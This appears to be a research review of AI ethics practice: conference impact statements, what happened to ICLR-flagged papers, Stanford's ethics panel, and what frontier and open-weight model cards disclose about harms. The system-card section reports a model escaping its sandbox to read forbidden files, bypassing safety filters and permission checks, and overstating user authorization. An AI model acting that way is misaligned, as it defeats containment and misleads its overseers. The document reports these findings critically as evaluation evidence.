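Music research offers a small comparison of these rules, in a field where some of the harms are hard to miss. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, examined two conferences and a set of 25 prominent papers on generating music. ISMIR, a conference on the computational analysis of music, offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement. Their counts sit next to those from NeurIPS as follows:

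| Papers | Rule | Number examined | Share with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Mandatory section | 1,898 | All, though about 10% in effect opted out |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Checklist; discussion optional | About 2,330 | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 133 | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, papers mentioning AI | Mandatory | 50 | 98% |
| Prominent music papers of the 2020s | Varied | 25 | 52% |

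When the discussion was optional, roughly three papers in ten included one, even when it did not count toward the page limit. Of the 37 statements at ISMIR, six only reported approval by a research ethics board, and two more did not discuss the ethical effects of the work. That left 29 papers, or 22% of the total, with statements that Barnett and colleagues count as effective. The most common topics were copyright infringement (13 papers) and lost jobs (8). Only three papers mentioned the climate, although Barnett and colleagues think it was probably relevant to most of the papers.

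At NIME, 49 of the 50 papers complied, but most authors wrote a paragraph about funding, consent and conflicts of interest. Barnett and colleagues regard this as shallow, but the authors were following NIME's guidelines, which list those topics and cover effects on society only in a catch-all phrase about other relevant context. Authors at NeurIPS had also followed the prompt they were given in 2020.

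Among the 25 prominent papers, 13 had a statement, with a median length of 147 words. None of the 25 mentioned the environment, and only two raised the possibility of copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of discussing copyright, because 20 of the papers had at least one author from industry. With so few papers, the evidence is only suggestive, but two examples show how little the presence of a statement can reveal. VampNet presents a music generator trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs and has no ethics statement. Moûsai, which presents another music generator, discloses the scraping of about 50,000 songs from Spotify, publishes the code for it, and argues in its ethics statement that the scraping was legal. That disclosure is specific and can be checked, but it expresses no reservations about the scraping.

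### Are checklists better?

The main argument for a checklist is that authors need to write only a few sentences, and no paper gets into review without them. NeurIPS also prints its guidance under each question, so authors see a list of possible harms while they are writing. This might help with the failures of imagination that Boyarskaya and colleagues described. A checklist also makes it acceptable for authors to answer "no." In free text, Xu and colleagues would probably have described only their one benefit, leaving readers to notice what was missing.

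However, although every author received the checklist questions in 2021, Liu and colleagues found no discussion of societal impact in about two thirds of accepted papers. Some who left it out had good reason to. For the rest, being asked evidently wasn't enough when they could answer "no" without penalty.

Barnett and colleagues object that the NeurIPS checklist is long and tedious, that it does not reach the papers' readers, and that it teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. The blank checklist takes up seven pages at the end of the template, and because authors must leave the guidance in place, most of that text is identical in every paper. Barnett and colleagues would prefer a mandatory extra page, good examples in the call for papers, and a deadline for the statement a week before the paper's, so that authors do not write the statement last.

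In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024), a co-author of the study by Liu and colleagues, proposes that researchers instead discuss harm in the related work section and cite what critics have already published about similar technology. Hullman thinks that machine learning researchers have neither the training nor the incentive to write well about harm, but that they know how to cite earlier work and expect trouble from reviewers if they leave out an important reference. Authors often write the related work section early, when they might still be able to change the project.

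A reader of Hullman's post replied that this would make matters worse. Authors would rush to find any critical paper they could cite before the deadline and copy the same few citations from each other, and critics would compete to write the one paper that everybody cites. Empty statements, the reader argued, only waste time. The risk seems real, because authors in 2020 stuck closely to whatever example they had. Still, a reviewer can check whether a citation supports the claim, which isn't possible with a sentence about what the authors feel.

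The same reader asked for evidence that impact statements had ever done anything except "pad papers with boilerplate," and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS authors omit them, then comparing the papers' effects a year later. A year is probably too short, and a paper's effects on society are very hard to measure. A more modest trial could remove the harm questions from half the checklists and count how many authors in each group discuss a harm or add a safeguard. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process, and its 2026 experiment is about how reviewers use language models.

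## Do authors change their research after an ethics objection?

Authors usually don't change their research after an ethics objection, at least when a conference has turned the paper down. Nishi and colleagues followed 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, that were never accepted there, and that later appeared in public in a new version. In 370 of them (83%), the authors had either not addressed the concern or changed only what they wrote about it. Earlier studies of ethics review looked at one round of reviewing at a time, so they could record what authors promised but not what those authors did afterward.

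### From a ticked box to a second version

Nishi and colleagues searched 185,194 reviews of 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 for a ticked "Flag for ethics review" box and found 2,498 flagged papers. The 2021 records contain no public flags, but the yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Those papers were hard to trace because authors often change the title, abstract and even coauthors before submitting again. The team searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, for variations on each title together with the authors' surnames and terms from the abstract, and found 6,618 candidates. The team read the 601 best matches alongside their originals and accepted 446 as later versions of the same project.

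For each pair of versions, the team found the objection in the original review and compared the passages it concerned. They classed a change as mainly rhetorical if the authors had rewritten only their claims or their discussion of limitations and harms. They counted it as a change in the research only if it involved procedures, such as consent, oversight and access to data, or methods, such as the data, the model and the experiments.

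| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |
| Total | 446 | 100% |

Authors changed their research in 76 papers, or 17%. Some added safety evaluations or checks for leakage (test data in the training data). Others introduced consent or institutional review board approval, removed identifying details, added workflows for annotators, or changed how they released their data. In three quarters of the 76 papers, they changed both procedures and methods.

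### What became of the promises

Comparing two versions of a paper can't show why the authors changed something, so the team also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. For variety, they picked 11 in which the research seemed to have changed, eight in which it hadn't, and six in which the authors had already been following the relevant practice. Those six show that a safeguard that first appears in the second version of a paper may have existed all along.

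Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length in their rebuttals and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the version they later made public. Nishi and colleagues do not count how often this happened. They attribute it to reviewers losing leverage once they can no longer raise the score. Liu and colleagues had found authors open to at least some suggestions in every public reply they read from NeurIPS 2021, but the ICLR histories suggest that such openness does not reliably predict what authors do after a rejection.

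Authors may also have had a less cynical reason to focus on other revisions. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who pressed the ethical point gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or a 5. That paper's authors could reasonably conclude that the ethical concern had not caused the rejection, and spend the time before the next deadline on the problems that had.

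Only three of the 25 researchers the team invited to an interview responded. One described adding tables and metrics, and said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers." Another had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip." The third accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but thought the main one was "really about my presentation." The third researcher's team cut the part the reviewers had focused on, but also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, which seems to go well beyond editing. This suggests that changes to a paper are harder to separate from changes to the research than the five categories make it look.

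### How solid is the 17%?

The biggest gap is the 1,411 projects that the team could not match to a later version. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the largest change possible, and this method would miss it. The research changed in 76 of 1,857 cases, or about 4%, if none of the unmatched projects changed, and in about 80% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the range is so wide that the 17% figure, which covers only papers matched to a later version, is weak evidence about flagged papers in general.

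The true figure is probably much nearer the lower end. About 44% of the flags date from 2026, so many of those authors had had only months to publish a new version. Rejected papers also disappear for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as a student graduating or a rival publishing first. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) offers a rough comparison, reporting that authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers and 20% of submissions overall. Even if the flags caused that whole difference, they would account for only nine withdrawals per hundred flagged papers. They probably caused fewer, because some reviewers flagged papers they just found badly presented. Some authors may also have continued the project after withdrawing the paper.

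Researchers sometimes drop work because of possible harm. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, three of whom had ended a project or an idea over its unintended consequences. An adviser turned down one idea because it could be misused, and another researcher changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. None of the cases the interviewees described was prompted by a conference reviewer.

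Nishi and colleagues also had no comparison group. Authors often revise rejected papers, and some would have added a leakage check or restricted their data even without a flag, so the effect of the flags on these 446 papers could be smaller than 17%.

Researchers could pair each flagged ICLR paper with an unflagged one on the same topic and with similar scores, then count the changes in both. This comparison would be feasible because a flag depends heavily on who reviews the paper. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees each. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers were flagged in both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not quite arbitrary.

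False alarms, by contrast, make the rate look too low. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. If a quarter of the 446 ICLR papers also had nothing to fix, the 76 changes came from about 335 papers, and the rate rises to 23%.

The coding is less of a worry. Four team members labeled the papers by hand and met regularly to calibrate, but they do not report how often they agreed when working separately. Some papers must have been hard to label. If authors add a sentence about consent, for instance, they may have started asking for consent or only reported that they already did. Still, a majority of these authors could have changed their research only if the team mislabeled nearly 150 papers, all in the same direction.

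The study deliberately covers only papers that ICLR did not accept, and some of these may have been flagged by a technical reviewer but never seen by an ethics expert. For its 2023 meeting, ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so a weaker paper could miss out on expert attention. To an unknown extent, the 17% therefore measures how authors respond to a flag without expert advice. NeurIPS in 2021 aimed to give every flagged paper two ethics reviewers, even if it was unlikely to be accepted, because the organizers hoped authors would use the advice in later versions. Nobody appears to have checked whether they did, and outsiders would struggle to because NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only with the authors' permission.

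### While the conference can still say no

Authors respond differently to an ethics objection when acceptance depends on their response. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions over ethical concerns. The ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion, but sometimes they asked for further experiments, a different dataset, or limits on access to the code and data. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers, requiring their authors to carry out mitigations, and eventually accepted all eight. The chairs rejected another paper because they thought its authors could not realistically make the changes before the final version was due.

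Other conferences made acceptance conditional about as rarely. At ICLR 2023, five chairs screened 190 flagged papers, the ethics committee examined at least 20 closely, and five were accepted conditionally. The conference rejected no paper on ethical grounds alone. NAACL, a language-processing conference, accepted six papers in 2021 after imposing conditions and rejected one, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. In the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track, Luccioni and colleagues counted 31 papers with confirmed problems and considered 29 of them serious or severe, but recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for only four.

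The eight out of eight at NeurIPS and the 17% at ICLR are not directly comparable, because some of the NeurIPS conditions may have concerned only the text, and the chairs had already removed the one paper whose authors could not comply. If rewording also counts as a response, which makes the comparison fairer, 51% of the resubmitted ICLR papers showed some response to the flag, compared with all eight NeurIPS papers. The gap is still wide, though eight is a small number.

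Some harms can no longer be repaired by the time a paper is under review. Interviewees in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* said that a team that hasn't yet told a company about a security flaw can often do so during the rebuttal, but a team that has treated its participants badly can't undo it. After running their own review process, NAACL's chairs found ethics review valuable but very difficult to do well at that stage, and wanted as much of it as possible to happen before submission.

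### Review before the work begins

Researchers rarely consider the consequences of their work early unless they are required to. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, all of whom called unintended consequences important, but none tried to anticipate them as a regular part of their work. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none. They thought about consequences when a grant application, a conference's ethics statement or an application to an institutional review board required it. Some trusted the review board to catch whatever they had missed, although under US rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research.

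The same people did change their work once a problem became concrete. Thirteen described adjusting a project, consulting an expert, taking up a new direction or stopping, usually after they had built or released something. One put a demo online, received more than a million adversarial inputs, spent nights debugging the demo and eventually posted a disclaimer.

In 2020, Stanford University began requiring researchers to complete an ethics review before its AI institute, HAI, would release their grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the panel that ran the process, the Ethics and Society Review. Applicants wrote a statement of at least a page about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to say what principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applied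 them. The organizers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

HAI first judged the proposals on merit and chose which ones it wanted to fund. At least two faculty members from different fields then read each chosen proposal, rated their concern from 1 to 5, and wrote comments. If the concern was high, the panel asked the applicants to respond, sometimes more than once. The panel could recommend against funding, but HAI made the final decision.

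The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response on all six of the large ones and on ten of the 35 smaller seed grants, and eventually supported every proposal. The panel asked one team that wanted to build AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers and whether the system would focus on the students who were easiest to retain. Before building the system, the team committed to designing it for a classroom with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity throughout.

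Another team planned to measure stress at work with a noninvasive method. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance, but they named no specific protection. When the panel asked which design features would address the risk, the researchers replied about data protection but not about what might happen after the technology left the laboratory. In the end, they promised to explain the technology's privacy features in all their papers. In the ICLR study, such a change would have counted as mainly rhetorical.

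Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23. Of these, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design; among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%. All were willing to go through it again, some only if required.

This 58% is based on what researchers felt, not on what outsiders could observe, so it can't be compared with the 17% from ICLR. The interviews offer a closer comparison. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and one of those four had reoriented the whole project toward privacy. Six more expected the process to shape projects that had barely begun. One saw merit in the panel's advice on data collection but had already collected the data.

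Between a quarter and five eighths of the interviewees changed their research or expected to, which is higher than the ICLR figure but a much less dramatic difference than 58% against 17%. The evaluation didn't measure what these researchers would have done without the panel, and a few had applied to the program partly because of the review. The interviews also took place too soon to establish whether teams kept their commitments. Stanford kept the requirement, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of running it.

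Conferences deserve little credit for reviews of this kind. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) dates Microsoft Research's ethics review to 2013 and Google DeepMind's review committee to 2019, before NeurIPS began its pilot in 2020. Luccioni and colleagues write that similar efforts at Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus, but the dates make this doubtful for Microsoft and DeepMind, at least if these are the same programs.

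Asking applicants about risks early is not enough by itself. The nanoscience applicants described by Prunkl and colleagues also had to list their risks at the funding stage, and they mostly wrote about laboratory safety. At Stanford, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had missed on 26 of the 35 seed projects. Most of the statements would have stayed incomplete if nobody had read and responded to them. Voluntary advice has fared worse. Two senior interviewees in the security study recalled a service that offered to answer authors' questions about the ethics of a paper but closed for lack of interest. One reason they gave was that the authors who most needed it might never have thought to ask.

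### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Most AI research doesn't pass through a grant program like Stanford's, so Nishi and colleagues propose using leverage that conferences already have. Authors who resubmit a paper would confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and its category, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the matter. The ordinary reviewers would learn nothing about the earlier reviews, scores or venue.

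This would help with timing as well as leverage. Authors have only weeks for a rebuttal or a final version, and NeurIPS rejected a paper in 2021 because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in that time. They often have months between conferences, enough to rerun an experiment or replace a dataset. At present they have little reason to use that time to address an ethical objection, because the next reviewers may never raise it. One interviewee in the security study had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds, a stronger objection than a flag.

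ACL Rolling Review already requires authors who resubmit a paper to link to the previous version and answer every criticism, and it can reject a resubmission that ignores relevant feedback. New reviewers see the old reviews only after writing their own. But it runs a single pool of reviewers for several conferences, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would have to agree to share information about each other's rejected papers.

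The secrecy in the proposal is justified. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 machine learning papers. Reviewers told that a paper had been rejected before scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). An ethics flag might well hurt a paper more than a plain rejection. Authors seem to expect such treatment. When ICFP, a programming conference, let them attach their old reviews, nobody did, and the conference dropped the option. A voluntary version of the proposal would therefore probably fail.

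A harder problem is that some flags are unreliable. In 2021, a single reviewer was responsible for 97% of the flags at NeurIPS. When two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both said there was no ethical issue about 35% of the time. If conferences carried over every flag, authors would have to keep answering some objections that no expert had endorsed. Conferences could carry over only the flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, but then they would need ethics reviews of weak papers, which ICLR put last in the queue in 2023.

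About three quarters of the flagged ICLR papers were rejected or withdrawn. At that rate, the 1,100 flags from 2026 would leave roughly 800 such papers to recheck. This would take 160 reviewers if each paper had one reviewer and each reviewer took five papers, roughly the average load of NeurIPS's ethics reviewers in 2021. NeurIPS recruited 128 ethics reviewers for its entire main track in 2022, and had 502 newly flagged papers in 2023.

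A smaller trial could begin with papers previously submitted to ICLR. ICLR publishes rejected papers with the authors' names, so the next conference's chairs could look up an earlier ethics flag and catch an author who failed to mention it. They could not do this for most papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML.

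## What do frontier model reports say about harms and safeguards?

No ethics reviewer can ask for changes to a model report, so developers largely decide what the public learns from it about possible harm. The most detailed reports discuss harm at far greater length than any impact statement. But most of that detail covers a few subjects, mainly weapons, hacking and misbehavior by the model itself. Developers now tend to disclose less about other subjects, such as energy use and bias, than they did a few years ago.

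### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard way to document a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. System cards came later to explain how a complete system works, including any filters, tools and access rules combined with the model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, report that both formats have become fairly standard, while several rival formats saw little use. They suspect that developers were wary of revealing possibly unlawful uses of training data. The contents of both kinds of card vary, most of all in which test results they include.

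### Inside a 200-page report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organizations. The contents list gives a rough idea of where the pages go:

| Part | Pages, roughly | Main subjects |
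|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, data workers, outside testing |
| Safety framework evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment risk |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability, and safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, hidden malicious instructions |
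| Alignment | 49 | Deception, rule-breaking, honesty |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work and other skills |

Anthropic keeps to this plan from one model to the next. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, covers the same areas in the same order. The commentator Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) works through a November card whose first five parts have the same numbers. A stable format makes models easier to compare, but it also lets a company carry over tests that are no longer informative.

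### Tests for dangerous abilities

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

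Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. For three kinds of automated test, it states which result would count as notable. On two long virology tasks, the notable score was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, well above the experts' average of 0.221. In the last test, the model must design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and even "low concern" would have required all ten. Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop it.

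These disclosures are specific enough for a reader to compare each score with its threshold. But readers cannot reproduce several of the scores, because they come from an earlier version of the model that had no safety training and that Anthropic did not release.

The judgment that Mythos 5.1 has not reached CB-2 is more consequential and depends much more on opinion. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it a 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. No expert gave it a 4. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, concludes that most of the determination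 depends on exercises like this one, in which people judged the model's ideas, strategy and technical advice to be inadequate.

Another exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the biologists specialized in plant pathology and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

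Its conclusion about CB-2 may still be right. The threshold covers everything from designing a weapon to releasing it, and the crop-protection exercise produced only a written plan. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, reviewers rated the plans marginally feasible. But Anthropic sets no cutoff for these exercises like the 0.80 it uses for the virology tasks, so readers who weigh the evidence differently have no agreed standard for judging it. A shorter report might have left out the crop exercise, and then nobody outside Anthropic could have raised the question.

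The evidence on automated AI research is even harder to examine because it concerns Anthropic's internal operations. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed this threshold because it sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress due to AI, and because the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers.

### Behavior and safeguards

Anthropic also publishes unflattering results about the model's behavior. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. During outside testing, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files it should not have been able to reach. In internal use, monitoring detected it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer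 than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean nearly a hundred per million. Its summary does not give the total number of completions.

The company also raised its overall estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low," citing incidents it had recently disclosed. These terms are vague, but readers can see that the estimate changed and why.

Product announcements can omit details like these. In its list of improvements, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) begins the paragraph on safety with the model's score on the company's automated behavioral audit, the best of any model. The system card also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in the real product, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. These results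 are compatible because the tests measure different things, but a customer who reads only the announcement's opening safety claim gets a more favorable impression.

The biggest difference from conference papers is in mitigation, which Liu and colleagues found that NeurIPS authors rarely put into practice. For weapons risks, Anthropic lists software that screens requests in real time, controls on who may bypass it, rewards for people who report ways around it, and security against theft of the model. It also devotes about seven pages of the cyber part to whether the safeguards cover the right requests and withstand attempts to evade them. It admits that they block some harmless work, and it reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards), though that is only reassuring to the extent that the testers tried hard to find one.

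The card comes out with the model, so readers learn about the release decision after the company has made it, but the card does include some of the reasoning. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with sensitive biology even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, and set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because its hacking ability had improved. These results apparently changed how Anthropic released the model, but that does not show that having to publish them changed anything, because the company could have run the same tests and imposed the same limits in private.

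A reader needs more than the card to follow the whole argument. Anthropic describes each new model as an update to a separate assessment of all its models. It published the latest assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), in redacted form in August. In it, Anthropic uses eight main claims, two of which have subclaims, to argue that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company had also updated its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the previous risk report, so "below the threshold" may refer to different thresholds in different reports.

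### What outside testers can see

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself. Outside testers contributed to some parts, and how much they can confirm depends partly on the terms they work under.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It worked under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access to the model, and used five tasks (METR, 2026). The evaluation looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary of the evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

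In the system card, Anthropic cites external testing as "consistent with" its conclusion about automated AI research. This support is weaker than it may sound, because an outside tester can agree with a company's broad conclusion without checking the reasoning behind it. METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

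METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under different conditions. METR (2026) had access to a version without the usual guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning, neither of which is available to ordinary users. In return, it signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Neither arrangement implies that a company removed anything important, but outsiders can't know what a tester under fewer restrictions would have written. METR at least states the conditions at the top of each report, so readers can take them into account.

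### Other companies' reports

OpenAI writes shorter reports than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's reports "giant doorstops" and finds OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" by comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) covers both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting in which the same model does more computation in parallel. OpenAI reduces testing by treating the results for the ordinary version as "strong proxies" for Pro and testing Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. That is sensible if OpenAI can predict where extra computation will make the model more dangerous, but an outsider would also want to check those predictions. Except where noted, the results come from offline tests, not the live product.

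Companies also emphasize different subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared reports on five leading models from 2025. Google had detailed sections on training data, sustainability and safety for Gemini 3. Meta stressed the environmental footprint of Llama 4, and OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations for GPT-5, including work by several outside organizations. Anthropic reported in most detail on Claude 4.5's behavior as an agent and on its alignment. These differences make it hard to compare the five models on questions such as which used the most energy or which was most likely to deceive its users.

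Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across these reports and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names. In the Hugging Face sample, more than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

### Models that anyone can download

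Safeguards work differently for open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and cut off abusive users, but a developer that has released the weights usually can't see what people do with them. A good model card therefore matters more to people building products on open-weight models.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had some kind of model card. Safety-specific fields were present for 376 models (75%) and an explicit license for 425 (85%), but only 106 (21%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

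The 75% figure is generous because Chae and colleagues searched for words connected with safety, which can't separate a test result from a disclaimer. They complain that many developers write only that a model "may generate harmful content," without describing the tests they ran, the failures they saw or the conditions under which the safeguards stop working. This resembles the boilerplate in the 2020 impact statements, but here another developer may rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to build on.

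Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's popularity and its safety documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a model's card contained. The developer's identity was a much better guide, with Meta and Google using many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. The evidence about developers is looser, since it comes from differences in keyword counts and from a software comparison that grouped cards by the same developer together based on their wording. Every model in the sample was among the 500 most downloaded, so popularity might still matter between these models and obscure ones.

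Still, the pattern makes sense if companies habitually reuse their last model card and demand for the new model does little to change it. Chae and colleagues also report that developers often train a model on text produced by another model but rarely document this in a standard way. People who use the model downstream then can't tell whether its refusals, or its failures to refuse, came from the other model.

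Licenses do little to fill the gap. About 61% of the 500 models have permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant broad rights to use and modify the model. Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the license terms mention it, so a well-meaning developer could download the model and never learn which uses Alibaba forbids.

### Harms that companies have stopped reporting

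Reuel and colleagues looked beyond weapons and hacking to seven kinds of social impact. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and another 248 sources from after release, most of them by independent researchers. Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on every subject:

- 0 for no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for" a problem;
- 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method;
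- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found the independent studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a study on bias had to contain a bias evaluation to be included. They included company release reports even if those contained no evaluations. The quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average only about 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes evaluations that developers published later.

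Combining those quarterly scores by year, with each model counting equally, gives the following averages:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, first three quarters (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
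| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Data and moderation labor | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. Companies used to do it, so technical difficulty can't be the main reason they stopped. Privacy reporting was thin throughout. The overall decline was uneven, and the average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, when the sample had only 11 models. New developers entering the sample could explain some of the change, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta evaluated bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

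In September 2025, the team interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One person at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate was a reason to play it down. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Interviewees explained that sensitive content scored comparatively well because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company that sells it. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the scores.

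Independent researchers can fill some of the gaps in release reports. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but nobody outside the company can measure how much electricity training used or find out what the people who labeled the data were paid. Only 8% of release reports included anything about labor, and almost no third-party work covered it either.

A longer report does not necessarily contain more information about harm. The 200-page card for Mythos 5.1 has two sentences on the people who label data and test the model. In them, Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gives no wages, countries or numbers of workers. The card has 40 pages on capabilities, which help customers decide whether to buy the model, and 27 on the model's welfare, but its table of contents lists no section on energy or emissions.

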